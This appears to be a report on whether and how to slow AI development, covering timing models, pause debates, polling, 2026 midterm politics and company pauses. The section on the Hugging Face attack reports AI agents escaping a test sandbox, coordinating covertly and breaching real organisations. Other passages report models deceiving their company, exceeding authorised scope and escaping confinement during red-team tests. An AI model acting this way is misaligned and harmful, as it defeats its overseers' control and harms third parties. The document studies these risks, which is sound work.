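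Changing other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people care less about years far in the future (Bostrom tries a discount of 3% a year), the wait in that example grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to zero. People who are old, sick or poor have less time to wait or less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

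In a later version of the model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Before AGI, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they make moderate safety progress. Once AGI exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it for safety research. He expects weeks or months of very fast progress, perhaps a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. If researchers can also run informative safety tests, they do better to let the results decide when to launch than to fix a date in advance, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing.

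This kind of pause delays the use of AGI but not its arrival. It requires a company to hold back a finished AGI while competitors catch up, and to keep control of it in the meantime. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has only a two-month lead when it faces this decision, and its AI, Agent-4, is already deceiving the company.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description fits some cells of the paper's table much better than others. By Bostrom's figures, a reader who believes in a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait more than nine years, nearly as long as Plan A. Bostrom also says that his results don't imply any particular policy. He wrote in a reply to critics on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that he would not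 endorse the person-affecting view all things considered.

### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a small chance each year of ending humanity. Using it remains worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10 and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5 and society should never start. Jones stresses that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

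The value of a year of life, v, rises as people grow richer, because they have more to live for and need the next dollar less. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With γ = 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk of extinction.

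In his second model society decides once, between using AI and never using it, and takes the whole risk immediately. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting when AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, with and without medical benefits:

| γ | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit when γ is above 1. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in the model, and halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2 or 3, the case for taking large risks therefore comes mostly from medicine, as it does in Bostrom's basic model. Someone who accepts those values of γ and expects AI to make people richer but not longer-lived should refuse any risk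 above about 7%. With γ near 1, wealth alone would justify a risk of about one in three.

Jones acknowledges leaving out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. The results contained a coding error, and a correction in August 2025 showed that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

### Future generations and slow benefits

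The calculation changes if people who don't yet exist count too. Suppose humanity could last another million years at its present size. A year's delay then loses a millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.0001 percentage points, a threshold 7,500 times lower than before. The main danger of waiting is now that something else, such as a war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, each year of delay has to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

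Taking the long view still leaves some reason to take risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying if a handful of executives will decide when to deploy AGI.

When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for AI that brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate rises from 30% to 91% (with γ = 2). But his model treats rejecting AI as permanent, so every later generation loses the longer lives as well. A country that waits ten years gives up ten years of them. The 91% figure is therefore an argument against a permanent ban and has almost no bearing on a delay.

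The toll of a delay depends less than one might expect on how quickly the benefits arrive. Suppose AI prevents another 5% of today's deaths each year, until it prevents them all after twenty years. Starting a year later would then mean 3 million more deaths in each of those twenty years. That adds up to the same 60 million as if the cures had arrived all at once, though the deaths come later.

Waiting does less harm if AI's benefits are smaller. If AI adds only twenty years to each life, someone who dies during the wait loses twenty years, while the average person loses sixty in a catastrophe. The break-even then falls from 0.75 points to 0.25. Waiting also does less harm if each year of delay holds up cures by less than a year. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to AGI would lower death rates quickly, because drugs have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients all over the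 world. Much of this work could continue during a slowdown. Under Plan A, for instance, companies keep selling AI up to the agreed ceiling, and medical researchers could use it. If they made half a year's progress in each year of delay, the break-even would be a little under 0.4 points.

Nobody can measure such small changes in a risk whose size is disputed. Even the hypothetical safety tests in Bostrom's model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The arithmetic is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks a two-year delay would be bad for people now alive has to believe that the risk is already tiny, that two years of research would barely change it, or that the pause would cause harm of its own.

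### Could a pause make things worse?

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a global pause that achieved its supporters' aims is unlikely ever to happen, and would do more harm than good if it did. She also puts the burden of proof on those who want a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of her guest post on LessWrong replied that most technologies carry practically no risk of catastrophe, so anyone who takes the danger from AI seriously has already met that burden.

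Belrose expects alignment research to stall during a pause because researchers would have no new systems to test their ideas on, and plausible but false theories would become accepted. This was a strong objection in 2023, and it resembles Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause then. It is weaker now that researchers have capable models to experiment on and are far from understanding them. Bostrom's claim that safety work goes fastest on the real system still supports the objection somewhat, but that is a reason to pause later, when there is more to study.

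A partial pause could also shift the work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. Bostrom lists this danger and several others: a national security exemption could push AI into military projects, a pause that came too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to repeat it, and an overhang could make progress more abrupt afterwards. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a supporter defended a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international rules were in place. Belrose replied that nobody is entitled to assume the rules would follow, and asked whether the stop-gap would be worse than nothing if they didn't. Pause supporters need an answer, and the best available one is to make a country's pause conditional on others joining. That reduces the harm if the pause fails, but it also makes any country less likely to pause first.

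Belrose also refers readers to a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett on the possibility of an indefinite pause. Politicians might announce a short moratorium and keep extending it, or find that nobody will take responsibility for ending it. On Bostrom's assumptions, people who never get superintelligence live another 40 years instead of 1,400, so for them a 1% chance of a permanent ban is nearly as bad as an extra percentage point of extinction risk. That 1% chance would more than double the harm from a one-year pause.

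Supporters reply that a pause can come with a condition for resuming. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. But a safety condition ends a pause only if somebody can meet it and the authorities agree that they have. A fixed expiry date protects better against a permanent ban, but it lets development restart even if the research has failed.

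Belrose's gravest worry is that the institutions needed to enforce a global pause would unacceptably increase the risk of "permanent global tyranny". Bostrom also mentions that a strong control apparatus could push the world in a totalitarian direction. The usual reply is that racing to build superintelligence concentrates power too, since whoever builds it first may be able to dominate everyone else. Barnett and Scher argue for a halt partly because of that danger.

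The power needed to enforce a pause depends largely on how long it lasts. As long as frontier training takes enormous data centres, inspectors can watch a small number of buildings and leave ordinary computer users alone. Better chips and algorithms would steadily increase the number of places inspectors had to watch. Bostrom's extreme case is a pause that lasts until a dangerous model fits on consumer hardware. Governments would then have to watch private computers or give up enforcing the pause.

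## Incidents, public opinion and politics as causes of a slowdown

Doubts about alignment slow AI development only when something makes the danger visible, people demand a response, and somebody with the power to stop the work, such as a chief executive, governor or president, decides that stopping is worth the drawbacks. In the United States, the danger became visible and people demanded a response in 2026. Decision-makers in some companies and dozens of towns chose to stop work, but those in Washington did not.

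### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

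Models had already deceived and disobeyed people in staged experiments, but sceptics could dismiss those experiments as contrived. This time the victim was a real company, which was the first to disclose the incident. OpenAI could have kept the incident private if the agents had stayed inside its own network.

By October, agents from several large companies had also breached the websites of private firms, research institutions and government agencies, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). OpenAI paused some of its training, cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model and postponed its stock market flotation. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. In late September, Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council, and several AI companies signed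 a voluntary accord with the White House. Members of Congress from both parties proposed laws, but Pointer reported that none was likely to advance soon, with Congress in recess before the midterm elections.

It is hard to tell how much of this the attack caused. The Federal Trade Commission also investigated AI companies that autumn, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The attack's clearest effect was on the people running the companies. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

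### Warnings from inside the industry

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

Alexandr Wang, while still Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay in late November that superintelligence "is arriving" and that how humanity acts over the next year will have great consequences. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humans could keep control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement. He also criticized the industry for what he called lazy thinking, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and the only problem left is to build it safely.

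Wang's alarm depends on his bold claim that the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, and that what remains is specialist know-how, experimentation and "plumbing". His main evidence is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said on 20 November he had found with the company's Claude model. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. The result is astonishing, but much of the work that AGI would have to do can't be checked line by line the way a proof can.

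He is much vaguer about what he wants done. As The Free Press Journal points out, he asks the whole industry to depart from its "default path" without saying whether Meta is on it. In a later post he added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on every laboratory to use the vast majority of its compute to serve customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. That would slow progress toward AGI considerably if companies did it, though it would also benefit any company that was better at selling AI than at inventing it.

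Politicians turned the essay into a much stronger demand. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and said this couldn't wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Wang's warning is useful to these politicians because it is difficult to accuse Meta's AI chief of not understanding AI.

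### Three open letters

People worried about AI have also tried to create pressure directly through open letters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised the first two.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company within months. However, the letter made it respectable to talk about a pause at a time when most politicians had hardly thought about the subject.

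The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". This would halt work on superintelligence but leave ordinary AI alone, which helps to explain why such different people signed. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry. No major government imposed the ban, but Ansari demanded something close to it a year later, so the idea had at least reached Congress.

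By July 2026, when *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the favoured word had become the milder "pacing". Two months later the same phrase was in the title of Amodei's essay, and Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". The letter can't explain all of this, since the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month. But the heads of two leading companies had publicly accepted pacing, which never happened with a six-month stop or a ban. They may have accepted it because it is a smaller demand, and because each of them can decide what pace counts as slow.

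### What Americans say they want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and most thought so before the attack. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC put a similar question to adults between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

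The headline figure moved by one point in the seven months between the two polls, even though AI agents broke into a well-known company and the heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown during that time. The questions aren't identical, and almost everyone in the second poll gave an opinion, so the comparison could hide a small change in either direction. But a majority was already worried in the first poll, and there is no sign here that the summer's events created that majority.

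Majorities in both parties also think AI is developing too fast. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those 60 and over. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who commented on the results for the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. People with that fear may want tighter control over who can use AI without particularly wanting its development slowed.

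Public support for stopping AI development depends on which kind of AI would be stopped. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute was campaigning for that position. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The two results are compatible, because many people want better medicines from AI but do not want superhuman AI.

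#### When the question mentions China

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would win, so a useful poll has to include that argument. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News survey of registered voters in which eight in ten wanted a careful approach to manage potential risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favors caution, because few people will tell a pollster they oppose being careful.

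Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that in April a majority of voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead.

An older survey from America's New Majority Project is more informative, because the group polled the same people twice. At first, 19% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% did, a shift of about one person in seven. 50% still preferred limits on AI development in the United States. In a real fight over a treaty, voters would hear this argument about China every day for months, probably in television advertisements, and the shift could be much larger.

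Americans care about leading in AI, but more of them prioritize keeping it under human control. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at least six out of ten, and 37% rated it ten. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Many Americans also doubt that their country is ahead. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June which country was more advanced in AI, only 18% of men and 7% of women named the United States, and far more of both named China.

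The polls are a weaker guide to what people would give up economically. Most adults told AP-NORC that growing the economy was also highly important, but they rated each priority separately rather than choosing between them. Nobody knows how the 64% would answer if a slowdown had just cut their pension funds by a fifth.

### How much voters care

Politicians can safely ignore majority opinion on AI if people vote on other issues. Whether polls show that AI affects how people vote depends a lot on how the question is worded.

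- In June, 1% of voters picked AI as their most important issue and another 3% put it second, according to Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Cost of living had 46% on the same measure.
- In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about, and let them answer in their own words. AI did not reach 4%, the cut-off for the published list. The economy had 29%.
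- Just before the vote, Reuters and Ipsos asked how important it was to limit the construction of data centres. According to *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026), 42% of registered voters called it very important or the most important issue.
- On election day, 23% of voters told NBC's exit poll that data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor, as reported by Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

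Some of the rise from 4% to 56% may be real, since a lot happened between June and November. Most of it probably comes from the difference between the questions. People asked to name one or two issues name the price of food and petrol, but many of the same people will say yes when asked whether data centres also matter.

The later questions are also about data centres, and someone who opposes a local data centre may have no view on superintelligence. Voters object to data centres because they fear higher electricity bills, damage to the environment and the loss of their jobs. Lori Lodes, who runs the campaign group Climate Power, said the issue had "really defined affordability" for people. If she is right, these voters came to care about AI through the cost of living, which they already cared about.

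In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff listed AI and data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

### The elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races. Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" but later stopped issuing new data-centre permits, lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium on building them. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio after attacking his support for data-centre tax breaks. Voters also decided about 40 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has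 Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

The local votes are good evidence because data centres were the question on the ballot, but the big races are not. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February, and 48% of the voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they were voting against Trump. Like Abbott, Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, had turned against data centres and still lost. A more direct clue is that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area but voted overwhelmingly for Republicans anyway (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

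Two networks of super PACs, funds that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation itself. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight, and its money comes partly from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their results:

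| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Share | 85% | 59% |

The industry's network backed many candidates in safe seats, which may be partly why it looks like the winner. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looked only at competitive races and also counted the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs. Of the twelve such races called by the next morning, the side these industries backed had lost nine, and about 73% of the money they had spent in those races had gone to the losing side. Neither count is strong evidence of how voters see AI regulation, because both AI networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates in general elections, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp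 and Wendler, 2026).

The sharpest contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. The win may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and by late October the industry's super PACs were changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

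Supporters of regulation gained some expertise in Congress when Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote far-reaching AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in the House. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so both parties have room to compete for voters' trust.

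### Money and the fear of falling behind

The enormous amount of money at stake in AI works against a slowdown. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware, and much of it was for AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. A company that pauses has to keep paying for its chips while customers go elsewhere. Governments have a stake as well, because investors see data centres as a pillar of the wider American economy, and the election results alone unsettled those investors.

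Industry lobbyists also have the easier job. Supporters of a law need a majority in the House, in practice 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, while opponents have to win at only one of those points. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman told advocates of regulation that they would need a broad coalition to find 60 votes. But the industry can't count on all the politicians it backs. Its network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

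Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would gain the advantage. He can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. So unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him, a federal law that slows frontier AI has to wait for his successor. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI better than top human experts may well have existed for more than a year by then. The new Congress can act sooner in smaller ways, by holding hearings and demanding documents. Senator Ed Markey has promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

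### Does it take a disaster?

In 2026, a frightening event was enough to cause a pause, which partly contradicts the common view that only a disaster would bring a real halt. The Hugging Face attack was nowhere near a catastrophe, but after it OpenAI held back training and a new model, and rival chief executives publicly agreed that the whole industry should slow down. Towns also restricted data centres without any AI accident to prompt them.

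But nothing in 2026 amounted to a halt. The companies' pauses were voluntary and mostly short, the accord with the White House has no legal force, and the local votes block buildings that developers can often put elsewhere. The pessimists could still be right about a halt. A disaster might lead to one where public opinion can't, by making it riskier for a president to do nothing than to act.

A disaster might also lead to a response other than a halt. If criminals used AI to cause a mass poisoning, voters would want to keep such tools away from criminals, and a government could do that without stopping AGI development. If people blamed a Chinese system, many would want America to go faster. A halt is the natural response only if the AI itself was clearly at fault, as it was at Hugging Face, and if governments have some means of enforcing one. The first disaster large enough to persuade everybody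 might also be too large to recover from.

Smaller shocks can also add up. If each incident like the one in July had a 5% chance of setting off a binding halt, ten of them would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of setting one off without any disaster. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from one incident to the next. It could rise if public anger builds up, or fall if people get used to AI agents breaking into things, as they have largely got used to human hackers stealing their passwords.

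## Pauses and speed limits set by AI companies

An AI company can stop its own work without legislation, and OpenAI and Anthropic each did so more than once in 2026. Until then, the industry's main plan for slowing down had been a promise to stop if certain conditions were met. Anthropic weakened its version of that promise in February 2026, and accidents or executives' judgment, rather than those conditions, led to most of the pauses that followed.

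### The conditional pause

A conditional pause is a promise to stop at a stated level of capability until safeguards exist. The company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and lists the protections a model with that ability would need. It then tests each new model. If a model has the ability and the protections aren't ready, the company stops training or withholds the model until they are.

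The promise to pause barely restricts a company while its models are weak, so people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can all accept it. It also gives the company a reason to start on safeguards early, because finishing them late would leave expensive chips idle. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the safeguards, and it can rewrite the policy if stopping is inconvenient.

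Anthropic published the best-known example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter security and testing at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put protections in place. In May 2025 it applied the third level's protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The promise could therefore do some good without a pause, by pushing Anthropic to build safeguards on time.

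Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic rebuilt it around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The company also removed its firm commitment to pause. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

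Anthropic's reason was competition. It argued again in June that a company that pauses alone mostly changes which company is in front. *The Checklist*, an older essay on the company's safety plans, gives a related reason for staying near the front: Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology.

These reasons are serious, but the resulting policy applies mainly when it is least needed. A company is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and that is when Anthropic now allows itself to continue. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so the condition for pausing may rarely hold. The best defence of the change is its honesty, since if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, governments were better off knowing that they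 couldn't rely on it.

Part of the promise remains in Amodei's November essay, where he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. But the decision would now depend on the company's own belief rather than on the result of a test it had described beforehand. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice the problem in time, or why he would then stop.

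### The pauses of 2026

Several voluntary pauses followed the February change within the year, although Transformer, an AI policy publication, had headlined its article about the change "The end of voluntary pauses".

The pauses and speed limits set by AI companies affected different stages of AI development. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks in simulated environments, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. After that, a company can use the model internally, release it to customers, or both.

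| Company and date | What stopped | Cause | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new controls | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Not published | Work that met the controls |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Existing products |
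| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same safety review | Start date not published | Existing products |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Breaches of real organisations during tests | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |
| Meta, disclosed by 15 September | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not published | Not stated |
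| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Work on weaker models, tests of its defences |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date published | Work on later models |
| Anthropic, disclosed 30 November | General release of some models, full internal use of one | Models below its required standard, unfinished testing | Not published | Limited internal use, testing |
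| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Precaution, with no incident | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects |

*Path to Astra* gives OpenAI's August dates, and Axios covered the 18 August announcement. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's August measures. Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report about GPT-6.1 Astra, and ETV Bharat quoted Mark Zuckerberg on Meta's delay.

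Only OpenAI's stop on 7 August looks much like the conditional pause that the idea's inventors imagined. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety framework, and it held back work that did not meet stronger controls. In most of the other cases, a model had already done something alarming or executives had decided to be careful.

OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had ended its September pause and resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted on 1 October. The public therefore learned of the restart about three weeks late, and a rival that had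 paused in solidarity would have spent those weeks waiting without knowing that OpenAI had resumed.

During the 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web depends on. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before restarting. That is a good result for confinement, but 11 days is hardly long enough to find out why a model tries to escape, or to train one that doesn't.

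Anthropic's delay is longer and, unusually, was not prompted by an incident. The company had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but now intends to start in January, or later if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. These staff have fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model. Smaller research projects continue, and according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

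Several entries in the table delayed a product but not research. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but by late November it was publishing measurements for GPT-6.2 and for another internal model beyond it, so the shelving was not pacing. Keeping a model off the market protects the public from that model and may lose the company a good deal of money, but it does not set back the company's progress toward AGI. If rivals keep training, even a pause in training delays AGI by less than the length of the pause.

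### Amodei's two plans

In September, Amodei proposed three steps that need progressively more cooperation. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. He did not insist on this order. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards together while legislators worked, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

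According to NDTV Profit, the evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman promising that OpenAI would do the same. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

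Altman's quick reply supports Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to follow. Amodei tells recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. The theory works best for cheap practices. Letting six people into the building costs far less than leaving a data centre idle, and OpenAI did not respond to Anthropic's six-week delay with its own delay.

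In November Amodei turned to legislation and set out five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Regulators could block internal training and use as well as a commercial release.
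- **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require every frontier company to give them employee-like access.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build still stronger ones.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The law would either limit the compute that companies spend on raising capability, or forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain level without adequate safeguards.

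For the last of these, Amodei prefers the rule about capability and would let an agency set the thresholds. This would be a conditional pause run by a regulator instead of the company. At least within the United States, it also answers the objection that led Anthropic to weaken its own promise, because a law would stop every American competitor at the same threshold.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

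### The speed limit on self-improvement

The waiting period is the most original part of the plan. A company that finishes a model significantly more powerful than its predecessors would not be allowed to use it to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. The responsible agency could extend the wait considerably, and there would be narrow exemptions for safety work. Researchers would use the time to examine the model.

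Anthropic is starting with a 14-day delay for its own models and may lengthen it later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* describes the measure as an experiment. The new model can be used for safety and security work from the first day.

A waiting period costs less time than it seems to, because researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime. If the new model would make them s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days delays the next generation by

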